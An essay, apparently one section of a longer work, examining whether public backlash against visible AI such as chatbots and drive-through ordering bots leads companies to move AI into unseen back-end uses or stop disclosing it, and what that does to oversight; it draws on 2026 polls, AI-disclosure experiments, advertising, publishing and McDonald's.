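# Whether Public Backlash Pushes AI into Less Visible and Less Overseeable Roles

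## The claim and how it can be tested

A bank can block a customer's card because an artificial intelligence (AI) program gave one of her payments a high fraud score overnight. When the card stops working, she asks the bank's chatbot for help, but it keeps misinterpreting her question, so she gives up and complains to the branch. She knows that the chatbot is AI and has a transcript of its mistakes, but she never sees the fraud score and may not know that the bank computes one.

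The chatbot is *personified AI*, which a company presents as someone to talk to, with a voice, a name or a character. The fraud score comes from *back-end AI*, which scores, sorts, decides or acts inside an organisation without addressing the people it affects. If complaints about chatbots become expensive enough, a company might keep its AI but move it where customers no longer notice it. *Anti-AI sentiment attaches to visible AI*, a post on a company blog, predicts that by 2030 AI will be "a background layer" with fewer labels and fewer visible surfaces. The post discusses consumer sentiment but not oversight. However, people seldom complain about a system they have never noticed, so moving AI into the background could also reduce scrutiny of it.

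### Four links

That worry is a chain of four separate claims:

1. Penalty: people penalise AI that they can see. They complain, buy elsewhere, refuse to work with it or press for laws, as they have with companion chatbots.
2. Response: operators react by moving the AI into background tasks, or by keeping it where it is and no longer mentioning it.
3. Scrutiny: AI in the background meets less scrutiny than it would have met in public view.
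4. Stakes: the lost scrutiny matters for advanced AI systems, whose errors could do far more damage than a bad chatbot answer. The concern is sharpest for *internal deployment*, the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, including models the company never releases.

*Backlash* here means consumer, worker or political resistance strong enough to harm the interests of whoever deploys a technology. Dislike alone does not qualify, so a person who tells a pollster that AI worries her but keeps using it does not count.

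The claim is that backlash pushes AI into back-end roles and that those roles receive less scrutiny. Either part could be false while the other is true. If back-end AI escapes scrutiny but would have spread just as fast had the public liked chatbots, then backlash did not cause the oversight problem, and improving public opinion of chatbots would not fix it. Backlash could also push AI into back offices that regulators inspect more thoroughly than anyone inspects chatbots, in which case it would have unintentionally improved oversight.

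### Four ways to respond to a rejection

When the public rejects an operator's AI, the operator can withdraw it and stop using it altogether. It can also improve the AI, keeping it in view and fixing what people objected to. Another option is *relocation*, which means moving the AI from a public-facing task to a background task. The operator can also choose *concealment*, which means keeping the AI in the same task but no longer disclosing its use.

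Only relocation and concealment support the claim, because only in those cases does the AI stay in use while the people affected lose sight of it. Withdrawal means that backlash reduced the amount of AI in use. Improvement also counts against the claim, because the operator made the system better in response to complaints, which is roughly the purpose of oversight.

Real cases are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. Withdrawal and relocation can look identical from outside, since a press release announcing the end of a chatbot fits both. Telling them apart requires knowing what happened to the model, the contract and the staff. Concealment and relocation are also hard to distinguish when a human employee now deals with the public in the AI's place. If the program still writes the replies and an employee merely sends them under her own name, the task is the same and the operator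 has concealed the AI. The operator has relocated it if the program now sorts incoming complaints by urgency for employees who write their own answers.

Any count of cases will be too low, because successful concealment leaves no public trace and the known cases are mostly ones that somebody exposed. Assuming that there are many hidden cases would be a mistake, because then no evidence could count against the claim. A case should count only if there is some record that the AI stayed in use.

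Public distrust gives operators a reason to hesitate before concealing their use of AI. *5 posts tagged “ai-backlash”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an August 2026 statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that the public's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He says people suspect that companies and governments are always devising new ways to take advantage of them. If he is right, a company caught hiding its AI will confirm its customers' suspicions. Whether that risk deters managers depends on how likely they think they are to be caught, and they may reasonably think it unlikely if the system never communicates with the public.

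### Why being seen and being overseen are different

*Visibility* means that the people affected can tell AI is being used. *Oversight* is the ability of someone outside the operating team to learn what a system does, judge it and force a change. A well-known reason to doubt that the two rise and fall together comes from a political science study of the United States Congress.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways Congress can oversee federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of what agencies do, on their own initiative, to find violations and deter others. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups notice a violation, report it and seek a remedy. The paper argues that scholars who had long accused Congress of neglecting oversight, because its members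 seldom went looking for misconduct, had considered only police patrols. Patrols take a lot of time and effort, much of it spent on activities that harm nobody, while fire alarms leave detection to the people who are harmed. A legislature that waits for complaints before acting may therefore be overseeing its agencies sensibly.

For AI, the equivalent of a fire alarm is *complaint-driven oversight*, which starts when an affected person notices harm and reports it. The equivalent of a police patrol is *inspection-driven oversight*, which starts with routine checks, audits or mandatory reports, whether or not anyone complains.

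For the bank customer to raise an alarm about her fraud score, she has to know that a program made the decision and have some reason to think it was wrong. The second condition is harder to meet. A chatbot's bad answer is itself evidence of a fault, but a blocked card isn't, because a correct score would also block the card if a thief were using it. If the program blocks the cards of one group of customers too often, no single customer can see the pattern from her own case. She also needs a way to complain to someone with the power to change the system.

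An inspector doesn't need any of this from her. An auditor with access to the bank's records can compare error rates across thousands of customers, and may find this easier with a scoring program than with a chatbot, because the program produces numbers rather than conversation. So a system can be invisible and still be closely overseen. A companion app, by contrast, may be highly visible yet draw few complaints because its users enjoy it, while no authority ever examines it.

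Neither complaints nor inspections are reliable everywhere. Interest groups can raise false alarms, and where several authorities share inspection duties, each has a reason to leave the work to the others. Moving AI into the background should weaken complaint-driven oversight almost automatically. Whether it weakens oversight as a whole depends on whether inspections exist, which depends on who writes the rules.

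Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* examines the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers matter a great deal because they lead to layoffs and reorganisations, but the public rarely follows the rules that govern them. Political parties and legislatures mostly stayed away too, and organised managers largely got the rules they wanted. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarised the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

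The effect can reverse quickly. A review of the book, *Quiet politics* (2011), gives the example of conflicts of interest at accounting firms, which were a dull technical subject until the energy company Enron collapsed. Once the public was paying attention, the usual tools of quiet influence became much less effective. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, which introduces a set of articles building on Culpepper's work, reports that salience is socially constructed and that businesses use various strategies to keep politics quiet. Taking AI out of customers' sight could serve as one of those strategies, whether or not anyone intends it.

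Together, the two arguments suggest that the loss of scrutiny could compound. Back-end AI produces fewer complaints, which makes inspection more important. Fewer complaints also mean less public attention, which gives businesses more say over whether anyone inspects them. This mechanism is only plausible, since McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about agencies and Culpepper about takeovers. The takeover rules had also always been obscure, and no backlash had pushed them out of view. Culpepper's work is therefore relevant to what happens when an issue gets little public attention, but it offers little evidence on whether companies respond to anger by making issues less visible.

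### The rival explanation

Back-end AI may be growing simply because it is profitable. A program that catches fraud or sorts job applications saves a company money whatever the public thinks of chatbots, so the company would install it even without a backlash. In that case, the penalty on visible AI would not be causing the spread of invisible AI, even though both are real.

In a related version of the claim, AI becomes less visible because it is convenient. *The Window of Critique for AI is Closing Fast*, an essay on AI in education, argues that technologies recede from view once they work well. Its main precedent is Australia's phone network. In 1996, after demonstrations outside state parliaments and a High Court challenge by nine councils, a Senate committee examining the sale of Telstra, the telephone monopoly, devoted a chapter to the environmental impact of phone infrastructure. The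 committee recommended ending phone companies' exemption from local planning laws. This never happened, and according to the essay, people stopped caring because the network worked. The essay argues that the same thing is happening with AI agents, programs that use software tools in a loop to reach a goal. The Browser Company's most popular feature is a morning briefing that an agent assembles from the user's calendar and email, and the user never has to learn that an agent is involved. The company did not hide the agent to escape hostility. Its chief executive, Josh Miller, thinks people want something calm to look at and have no interest in the machinery.

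The phone story is one writer's analogy, and it is imperfect because telephone cables do not make decisions such as who gets a loan. But it shows that AI can become less visible without any backlash. Evidence supports the claim only if the rival explanation would not also predict it.

| Evidence | If backlash drives AI into the background | If returns or convenience drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Background use speeds up after a rejection | Background use grows at the same pace before and after |
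| Similar operators | Those that suffered a rejection move further than those that did not | Both groups move about equally |
| What moves | The rejected model, contract or team turns up in a background task | The background project has its own budget and history |
| Internal reasons | Managers cite complaints, boycotts or bad press | Managers cite cost, speed or accuracy |
| After anger fades | Some AI comes back into view | The AI stays where it is |

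Timing is the easiest of these to observe and the least informative. Companies are adding AI to nearly everything, so background use will have risen after almost any event. A comparison between similar operators is much better evidence, and a document in which a manager orders AI moved to the back office because customers hate it would be better still. Such documents are presumably rare, since a company that is concealing something has good reason not to write it down.

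The two explanations can also both be partly right. A company that never moves an existing AI system out of public view may still start its next three projects in the back office, because a public-facing project now carries a risk of boycott and a background project does not. Over some years, such choices would shift the mix of AI towards uses that the public cannot see, without anyone hiding anything. A search for dramatic reversals would miss this shift. Only the comparison between operators, or between industries with more and less public anger, might detect it.

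Credit scoring, fraud detection and content ranking on social media are among the best-documented background systems. They began in the background rather than moving there after a public backlash, so they give no evidence for or against the response link. They do provide a long record on the scrutiny link. It shows how outsiders learned about faults in systems that the people affected rarely saw, how long it took, and whether anyone could force a correction. That record may overstate how well outsiders can scrutinize AI that companies have only recently moved out of view, because lawmakers have had decades to write rules for credit scoring and far less time for newer systems.

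### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

National polls provide some evidence about the penalty link, but less than their headlines suggest. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults on June 22-28, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Respondents said whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited.

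The share of U.S. adults more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021, under a differently worded question, and 38% in December 2022, under the present wording. It reached 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Adults under 30 are an exception to this pattern, with the share rising from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

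A blunter question produced a similar majority in an Ipsos (2026) poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, which surveyed 2,545 adults on October 9-13 with a margin of error of 2 points for the full sample. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The same people divided almost evenly on whether AI is good for them personally, with 50% calling it good and 49% bad. That gap matters for the penalty link because people who think a product harms society but helps them may well keep using it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found this combination in March, with use rising while opinion soured.

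The third poll, described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), asked about the speed of AI development. AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24-28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the United States is developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. The result looks solid, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had found 63% in February, even with 16% of respondents saying they were not sure.

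Although this wariness is broad, AI is not yet a leading political issue. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that only 16% of Americans named it as a policy priority in September, though that was more than double the share in December. On Culpepper's argument, AI's low priority leaves businesses considerable room to shape the rules, probably more on an obscure matter such as scoring than on chatbots for children.

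Opposition has grown fastest against data centres, which people can see. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% within months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. This fits the idea that hostility needs a visible target. But it only weakly supports the penalty link, because people can object to a data centre's use of water and electricity without minding what its computers do.

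None of the three main questions separates personified AI from back-end AI. When asked about "AI in daily life", one respondent may think of a chatbot and another of a credit check. The questions also don't cover whether people have complained, cancelled or boycotted anything, or whether they would mind AI less if they did not know about it. Labeling experiments, in which people judge the same work with and without being told that AI made it, come closer to measuring a penalty for visible AI.

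The surveys collected in *Anti-AI sentiment attaches to visible AI* cannot support its claim that hostility is directed at the AI people can see. By the post's own account, none of them asks about spam filters, fraud scoring or route planning, so they could not have recorded anger about those uses. A Bentley-Gallup survey that the post cites did ask about one hidden use. Sixty-nine percent of Americans thought AI does a worse job than a person at recommending whom to hire, about level with driving (68%) and above medical advice (62%). Job applicants do not usually see the program that screens them, yet respondents rated this use of AI as poorly as anything on the list.

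## AI that is kept but not mentioned: advertising, publishing, games and office work

Labelling experiments estimate the penalty for disclosing AI use. If the penalty is large, an operator has a reason to keep using AI but stop disclosing it.

### What a label costs

Researchers have tested the effect of disclosing AI use most thoroughly in creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments run between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants rated poems and stories, mostly by ChatGPT, and some believed a person had written them. Disclosing the use of AI lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

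That is a small drop, but the researchers could not get rid of it. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes their attempts, which involved 27,491 participants. They replaced prose with poetry, and human characters with aliens, animals and robots. In an experiment with 3,590 people, they asked some to judge the text as art and others to judge its coherence and logic. They also gave the program a name and a gender, or had people first read about machines' impressive abilities. Readers who learned that a human author had used AI as a tool were as harsh as those who thought AI had worked alone. The best explanation for the lower ratings was that people saw the work as less authentic.

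The participants came from an online platform whose users are fairly tech-savvy, and authenticity presumably matters more in a poem than in a fraud score. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, an early draft by the same team (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), found no meaningful effect for some kinds of writing, which is a reason not to rely on any single experiment of this type.

Larger effects appear when people judge the person or firm using the AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only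 proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, and it fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, though less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

The label also matters when AI is a selling point. Mesut Cicek and colleagues showed more than 1,000 US adults descriptions of goods and services with and without the words "artificial intelligence". Products described as using AI were consistently less popular, according to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), and the effect was stronger for products that people considered risky. Participants only said what they would buy, so the result may not hold for actual purchases.

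Advertising provides evidence from actual behaviour. Researchers at New York University and Emory University compared adverts by human experts with adverts that AI had modified or created from scratch. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the fully AI-made adverts drew up to 19% more clicks than the human ones, but telling consumers about the AI cut clicks by 31.5%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that both figures come from a field test on Google's display network and that the 31.5% drop is relative to an unlabelled human-made advert. Disclosure therefore left the advertiser with fewer clicks than if it had never used AI.

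### Evidence that the penalty is smaller

Consumers say they are more relaxed than this. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising, surveyed 505 Americans aged 16 to 43 between October 2025 and January 2026, according to IAB Hong Kong's *IAB Releases Industry's First AI Transparency and Disclosure Framework* (2026). Of these, 73% said clear disclosure would either make them more likely to buy or make no difference. Tubefilter's *An AI "perception gap" is separating consumers from brands* (2026) cites this figure as a reason for brands to disclose. In a VML Intelligence survey reported by Digiday, only 21% said they would like a campaign less if they found out that AI had made it.

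These surveys conflict with the field test less than they seem to. The 73% includes both people a label would attract and people who would not care, so a label would put off at most 27%. If that 27% stopped clicking and nobody else changed, a firm would lose about a quarter of its clicks even though most customers did not mind the label. That is not far from the field test's 31.5%.

A much larger dataset suggests that consumers respond less well to adverts when they suspect AI, even without a label. In July 2023 Taboola, a company that places adverts on news sites, gave advertisers a free tool for generating images. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts with AI images and adverts with human-made ones that the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign. None disclosed the use of AI. Across 4,633 adverts from 202 advertisers, the AI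 images did about as well as the human-made ones. AI images that people took for human work got significantly more clicks than human-made images, but those that looked like AI did not. People judged more than 45% of the AI adverts to be definitely or probably human-made.

The images that looked like AI also tended to have intensely saturated colours, which some viewers may have disliked, so we can't be sure that making AI images look less like AI helps.

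Kraishan (2026), in *The AI Invisibility Effect*, analysed 1,484,633 reviews of 422 apps and found that 47.4% of the apps had AI features but only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI. Apps with AI had lower ratings, but the relationship reversed once Kraishan controlled for whether reviews mentioned AI and for other features of the reviews. He concludes that recognising AI, rather than its presence, causes the lower ratings. That may be right, but people often write reviews because something annoyed them, so a faulty AI feature could cause both the mention and the low rating. Reviewers who don't mention AI may still have noticed it, since few list every feature of an app. For assistant apps, the association between AI and ratings was positive, which is evidence against a general dislike of personified AI.

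Overall, the evidence for a penalty is fairly strong, particularly for creative work and advertising. The size of the penalty is much less certain, and it largely determines whether a firm gains by hiding its AI.

### When hiding pays

A firm that wants to keep its AI can disclose it and take a sure loss, or hide it and risk a larger one. Disclosure costs D. Concealment costs E if somebody exposes it, which happens with probability p, and nothing otherwise. On average, concealment is cheaper when p × E is less than D. If exposure would cost twice as much as disclosure, a firm that cares only about money will hide its AI whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below one half.

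The firm can also stop using the AI. Suppose an advertiser earns $100,000 from a campaign with human-made pictures, and its earnings are proportional to clicks. Based on the NYU and Emory figures, an unlabelled AI campaign would earn $119,000 and a labelled one $68,500. Suppose also that exposure would cost $200,000 (an invented figure) in lost sales and damage to the brand. The table shows expected earnings on these assumptions.

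| Chance of exposure | Hide the AI | Label the AI | Use human-made pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $115,000 | $68,500 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $109,000 | $68,500 | $100,000 |
| 20% | $79,000 | $68,500 | $100,000 |
| 30% | $59,000 | $68,500 | $100,000 |

In this case, an advertiser earns the most by hiding its use of AI if the chance of exposure is below 9.5%, and by using human-made pictures if the chance is higher. Hiding the AI earns more than labelling it until the chance of exposure reaches about 25%. Labelling earns more than using human-made pictures only if AI saves more than $31,500 in production costs.

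If a label instead cut the AI campaign's earnings by only 6.2%, the average drop in ratings in the creative writing experiments, the labelled campaign would earn about $111,600, more than a campaign with human-made pictures. The firm would then hide the AI only if it put the chance of exposure below 3.7%. This is only an illustration, because ratings of stories are not sales, but it shows that disclosing AI use can be more profitable than hiding it when customers mind AI a little and exposure is a real risk.

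If a designer leaves on bad terms with a folder of prompts, the firm might raise its estimate of p, the chance of exposure, from 5% to 20%. At 20%, the hidden campaign is no longer the best option and falls well behind human-made pictures. The risk also grows with the number of campaigns. A company that runs 20 a year, each with an independent 5% chance of exposure, has a 64% chance that at least one is exposed. One exposure may damage the reputation of everything a famous brand sells, while an obscure advertiser with a single banner has little reputation to lose. The calculation therefore predicts that well-known brands will be more careful than unknown ones.

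A labelling law can discourage hidden AI through fines or by making the AI easier to detect, and detection matters far more. Adding a $5,000 fine to the $200,000 only lowers the break-even point between hidden AI and human-made pictures from 9.5% to 9.3%. Digiday's *The ad industry has an AI label problem* reports that the IAB's guidance recommends that each advert's file carry a machine-readable record of how it was made, so that platforms such as YouTube can detect the AI and add their own label. If that works, p rises sharply, at least for advertisers who don't strip the record out.

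An effective law might not produce many labels, however. With the figures in the table, a firm that can no longer hide its AI goes back to human-made pictures. The law can also change how people work before any customer sees a label. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* tests this with people making images with AI. The paper predicts that creators who expect disclosure will fear that audiences will overlook their own contribution, and will adjust how they work with the AI.

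### What advertisers did

At the 2026 Super Bowl, 15 of the 66 adverts promoted AI or were made with it. In Digiday's *AI’s branding problem is why marketers keep it off the label*, Nada Bradbury, chief executive of the advert registry AD-ID, says she believes AI use was much more common than anyone knows but "nobody's willing to talk about it". Bradbury is well placed to hear about undisclosed use, and marketers have an incentive to hide it, but her claim is unconfirmed. Digiday itself calls the idea that many marketers kept quiet an assumption.

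Many executives may see no reason to hide their use of AI, because they believe customers like it. The IAB found that 82% of advertising executives thought young consumers felt positively about AI-generated adverts, while 45% of those consumers did.

Ally Bank gives clearer evidence of motive. Its marketing chief, Andrea Brimmer, told Digiday for *The AI paradox* that the bank is testing automated tools for buying advertising space and uses AI for back-end content work, but has not used it to produce any creative work that consumers see. She said that younger people in particular reject anything AI has made, and Digiday reports that she doubts the gains are worth a public backlash.

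Ally is a better example of a firm starting its AI projects in the back office because customer-facing uses look risky than of a firm relocating AI. It did not take an AI advert off the air and use the same system elsewhere. Brimmer's fear of backlash explains why the bank's adverts contain no AI, but not why it uses AI in media buying. She justifies that use on grounds of efficiency, and the bank would probably want it even if customers loved AI adverts.

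Other brands set similar limits on AI, but their reasons are less clear. The clothing retailer Duluth lets AI agents handle bidding for advertising space but keeps its brand voice and humour under closer human supervision. LUNA Bar, a snack brand, uses agents only for brainstorming. Some of this caution is about losing control, since marketers have little insight into how the agents make decisions. Matt Barash, an executive at the advertising technology company Nova, gives a purely commercial explanation. He says the most valuable uses of AI in advertising, such as spotting a successful advert and adapting it quickly for other channels, were never visible. Barash sells such a service, but his point illustrates the rival explanation.

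Some brands advertise the absence of AI. Aerie, an underwear brand, has pledged not to use AI-generated bodies or people, and the baby products company Coterie has promised no AI-generated images in its social media marketing. These pledges count as withdrawal or abstention, so backlash here reduced the use of AI. But neither covers writing copy, choosing audiences or buying ad space. Justin Booth-Clibborn of the animation company Passion Pictures told Digiday that posing as anti-AI is "very dangerous" for a brand because anyone who looked closely would find AI everywhere.

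The industry's own rules don't require disclosure of most of this hidden use. IAB (2026) requires a consumer-facing label only when AI could mislead a reasonable person about authenticity, identity or representation. An advert with a synthetic person needs a label, but one with only a retouched background or improved audio does not. New York's law is similarly narrow and has required disclosure of AI-generated humans in advertising since June 2026. Narrow rules are easy to defend, because labels would soon become meaningless if every advert with automatic subtitles needed one. But a firm that fears labels can easily keep using AI for the exempt tasks.

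### Publishers and game studios

Book publishing faced a clear backlash against AI. In June 2025 authors published an open letter asking American publishers to promise never to release books created by machines. KPBS (2025) reported that more than 1,100 people signed the accompanying petition within 24 hours. In 2026 publishers cancelled several books after allegations that their authors had used AI.

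Publishers kept using AI. In Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026), the journalist Jane Friedman says the biggest publishers have all acknowledged using AI in their business operations, while promising to protect human creativity and trying not to offend readers. Employees of HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette told Wired that their companies used AI for marketing and communications, according to IBTimes UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes* (2026). They described pressure to adopt it and worried about copyright, surveillance and their jobs.

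AI disappeared from the books and turned up in the back office, which fits the claim but supports it less than it first appears to. The cancelled books were the work of individual authors, and no publisher is known to have moved an AI system from manuscripts to press releases. Marketing departments in most industries have adopted AI without a petition like the one from novelists. Publishers Weekly reports a Book Industry Study Group survey in which nearly half of book professionals used AI for work and 98% had significant concerns about it, so disapproval evidently did not stop them from using it.

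The publishers are also only partly concealing their use of AI. They admit to using it in general, but a reader can't tell whether it wrote a particular blurb. A general admission puts off far fewer customers than a label on each item, because they don't have to think about it when they buy. The calculation above leaves out this option because it treats disclosure as all or nothing.

Valve, which runs Steam, the largest shop for PC games, has required developers to disclose AI use, but in January 2026 it narrowed the rule to content that players encounter. A studio still has to disclose AI-generated character faces, but it no longer breaks the rule if it doesn't mention that its programmers write code with AI. There is a good reason for the change unrelated to backlash. AI coding tools are so common that a label covering them would appear on a large share of games and give players little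 information. Still, the rule now requires disclosure only for AI use that players can see and object to.

### Workers who hide AI from their employers

Individual employees also hide their use of AI, and *Workers are increasingly looking for ways to hide their AI usage* (Cawley, 2026) reports that more of them are trying to. This can be evidence that consumer backlash makes AI less visible, but only when employees are hiding it from customers or clients, as the graphic designer in Schilke and Reimann's experiments has reason to do. An engineer who pastes a report into a chatbot that his company forbids would hide it from his manager even if every customer approved.

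The most detailed study of unapproved AI at work is mostly about the engineer's situation. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one operator reported no unapproved use, and it had blocked such tools early. Some interviewees at other operators estimated that 80% or 90% of staff used unapproved AI.

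They gave mundane reasons. Staff wanted to save time on drafting and summarising, public chatbots were easy to reach on their phones, and official approval was slow, with one operator working in five-year planning cycles. In some cases nobody had meant to break a rule, because software suppliers had switched on AI features in products the operator already used. Customer anger was not among the main causes. The study is therefore weak evidence that public backlash causes concealment, although it is very informative about how concealment affects oversight.

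It also offers a parallel to the claim, with the pressure coming from employers instead of the public. Several interviewees warned that strict bans push AI use onto personal devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all". Many operators therefore preferred to monitor use and provide an approved alternative. The operator that banned the tools early reported no use, but interviews with managers cannot show whether it had stopped the use or lost the means of noticing it.

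### How much oversight is lost

When an advertiser hides its use of AI, outsiders lose very little. The advert is still public, and a false claim about a loan's interest rate is false whether a person or an AI made the picture. Customers can complain and regulators can act without knowing which tool the agency used. The exceptions are cases where the AI is itself the deception, such as a testimonial from a customer who doesn't exist, and the IAB's rule covers those cases. Hiding AI in an ordinary advert also denies people the chance to boycott it on principle, which matters to them but has little to do with safety.

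A blurb or a game's code is similar, since readers and players can judge the result. Authors may have more to lose, because they can't object to a publisher's use of their manuscripts if they never hear about it.

The loss can be much greater in critical infrastructure than in advertising. Hiding the use of AI in an advert mainly weakens complaints, but here it also undermines inspections, because the people who would check the work rely on records of how staff produced it. Australian law requires these operators to report cyber incidents and maintain a risk management programme, so oversight through inspection does exist. But if an engineer uses an unapproved chatbot to prepare a technical report, the file may contain no trace of it. An inspector would see a report by a qualified engineer and have no reason to check for the errors that chatbots make. After an accident, investigators might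 be unable to trace a wrong figure to its source. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that such organisations can appear compliant while lacking the evidence to prove it.

So far, the evidence mostly shows a risk of harm rather than actual harm. Interviewees described staff uploading engineering drawings and, in one case, code containing personal information, but they reported no major incidents. They also knew of no unapproved AI in safety-critical systems and no unapproved agents acting on their own. This is only partly reassuring, because the interviewees were senior staff describing what their subordinates hide from them. At one operator, employees had built their own AI systems to search collections of documents, and management found out only when the employees wanted to share them.

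Operators can still see some of this use, however. At one of them, software that watches for sensitive data leaving the network raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Readers have no comparable way to detect AI in a publisher's marketing department. Much of the lost oversight in infrastructure is therefore recoverable if operators keep monitoring and regulators ask to see the results. A ban that drives the same work onto private phones would hide it from both.

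## Customer service bots and drive-through voices

A restaurant can't hide a machine that takes orders aloud as easily as an advertiser can leave the label off an AI-generated picture. Customers hear the machine's mistakes as they happen and can film them. If backlash pushes AI into the background anywhere, it should do so in customer service, where people deal with personified AI directly and often dislike it. McDonald's and the Swedish payments company Klarna have both publicly pulled back from this kind of AI and given reasons.

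### McDonald's

McDonald's bought two AI companies in 2019. Apprente was developing software to take spoken orders, and Dynamic Yield made software that chose which items a menu board promoted based on the weather or time of day. McDonald's sold both in 2021. IBM bought the voice-ordering unit and began testing AI order-taking at more than 100 US restaurants, according to Restaurant Business' *Reassessing McDonald's tech deals from 2019*.

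Customers posted errors made by McDonald's drive-thru AI on TikTok. Morris (2024), in *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*, describes people getting nine sweet teas or pats of butter they hadn't ordered. In June 2024 McDonald's ended the partnership and said it would remove the system from its restaurants by the end of July.

The Drum's *After retiring its automated drive-thru assistant, McDonald's remains bullish on AI* attributes the decision to the TikTok backlash. McDonald's did not, saying instead that the test had given it confidence that voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future, and that it wanted to explore other options. This statement is weak evidence, since a company would rather not admit that jokes changed its plans. But Restaurant Business reports that executives had long said the technology wasn't ready. Other chains kept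 their ordering bots while TikTok users mocked them, and Wendy's had its own system in nearly 100 restaurants by early 2025. Many of the chains most eager to use the technology had weak sales and needed the savings, whereas McDonald's could afford to wait.

Poor accuracy therefore looks like the main cause, though ridicule may have sped up the decision. The two are hard to separate because the wrong orders were mostly what made people laugh at the videos.

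After the retreat, McDonald's added a lot of AI that customers never talk to. *McDonald's Adds AI Tools to Restaurants* (2025), from the convenience store trade association NACS, describes sensors on fryers and ice cream machines that let AI predict breakdowns. McDonald's was also introducing AI tools for managers and exploring cameras that would check orders before staff handed them over. The dates count against calling this relocation, because McDonald's had hired Google Cloud to put the necessary computing power in its restaurants in late 2023, about half a year before it dropped IBM's system.

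The Google deal came before the retreat, but possibly not before the ridicule, since The Drum reports that customers began posting videos soon after the 2021 launch. Dynamic Yield is better evidence because McDonald's was already buying AI to choose what its menus promoted two years before the IBM test began. McDonald's chief information officer, Brian Rice, also justified the newer projects by citing broken machines, wrong orders and stressed crews. The rejected system stayed out of the back office, and IBM offered it to other restaurant chains, where it would still talk to customers.

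In June 2026 McDonald's was again testing a voice assistant, a new one called Archy, at five US restaurants, according to The Washington Times (2026). Durbin (2026) reported in *McDonald's bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover* that by September Archy could take orders in English and Spanish with 90% accuracy. Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026) says a broader US rollout is expected in 2027. It also cites a 2025 study by the research firm Intouch Insight, in which AI drive-throughs got 83% of orders right, against an industry benchmark of 87%.

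Archy may therefore be more accurate than a typical drive-through, but the figures come from different methods. A franchisee claimed on X that Archy had completed about 90% of more than a million transactions without human intervention. That rate doesn't measure accuracy, because an employee who steps in can still get the order right. As of June, McDonald's had not confirmed the claim.

McDonald's has a strong financial reason to keep trying. Its chief financial officer, Ian Borden, said Archy could eventually save at least 50 hours of labour a week in a typical restaurant, or about 35 million hours a year across roughly 13,500 US restaurants. Borden said the company did not intend to cut staff and that employees could spend the time on hospitality or on breading chicken by hand. With savings that large, ridicule was more likely to delay AI ordering than to end it.

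McDonald's withdrew one system and later introduced a better one in the same place, which counts against the claim. Its background AI also grew, but as part of the same programme: Archy is the voice of a larger system, ArchIQ, which also automates inventory and staff scheduling. QSR Web's *McDonald's commits $8.5B to restaurant modernization* (2026) reports that the company expects ArchIQ, simpler operations and redesigned restaurants to bring the average US restaurant about $100,000 a year. That expected gain is reason enough to install ArchIQ, regardless of how customers reacted to the IBM test.

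Customers are better placed than staff to complain about the AI, however. A customer who gets the wrong drink knows that Archy took the order, but a crew member who gets fewer shifts may not know whether ArchIQ or the manager decided that.

### Klarna

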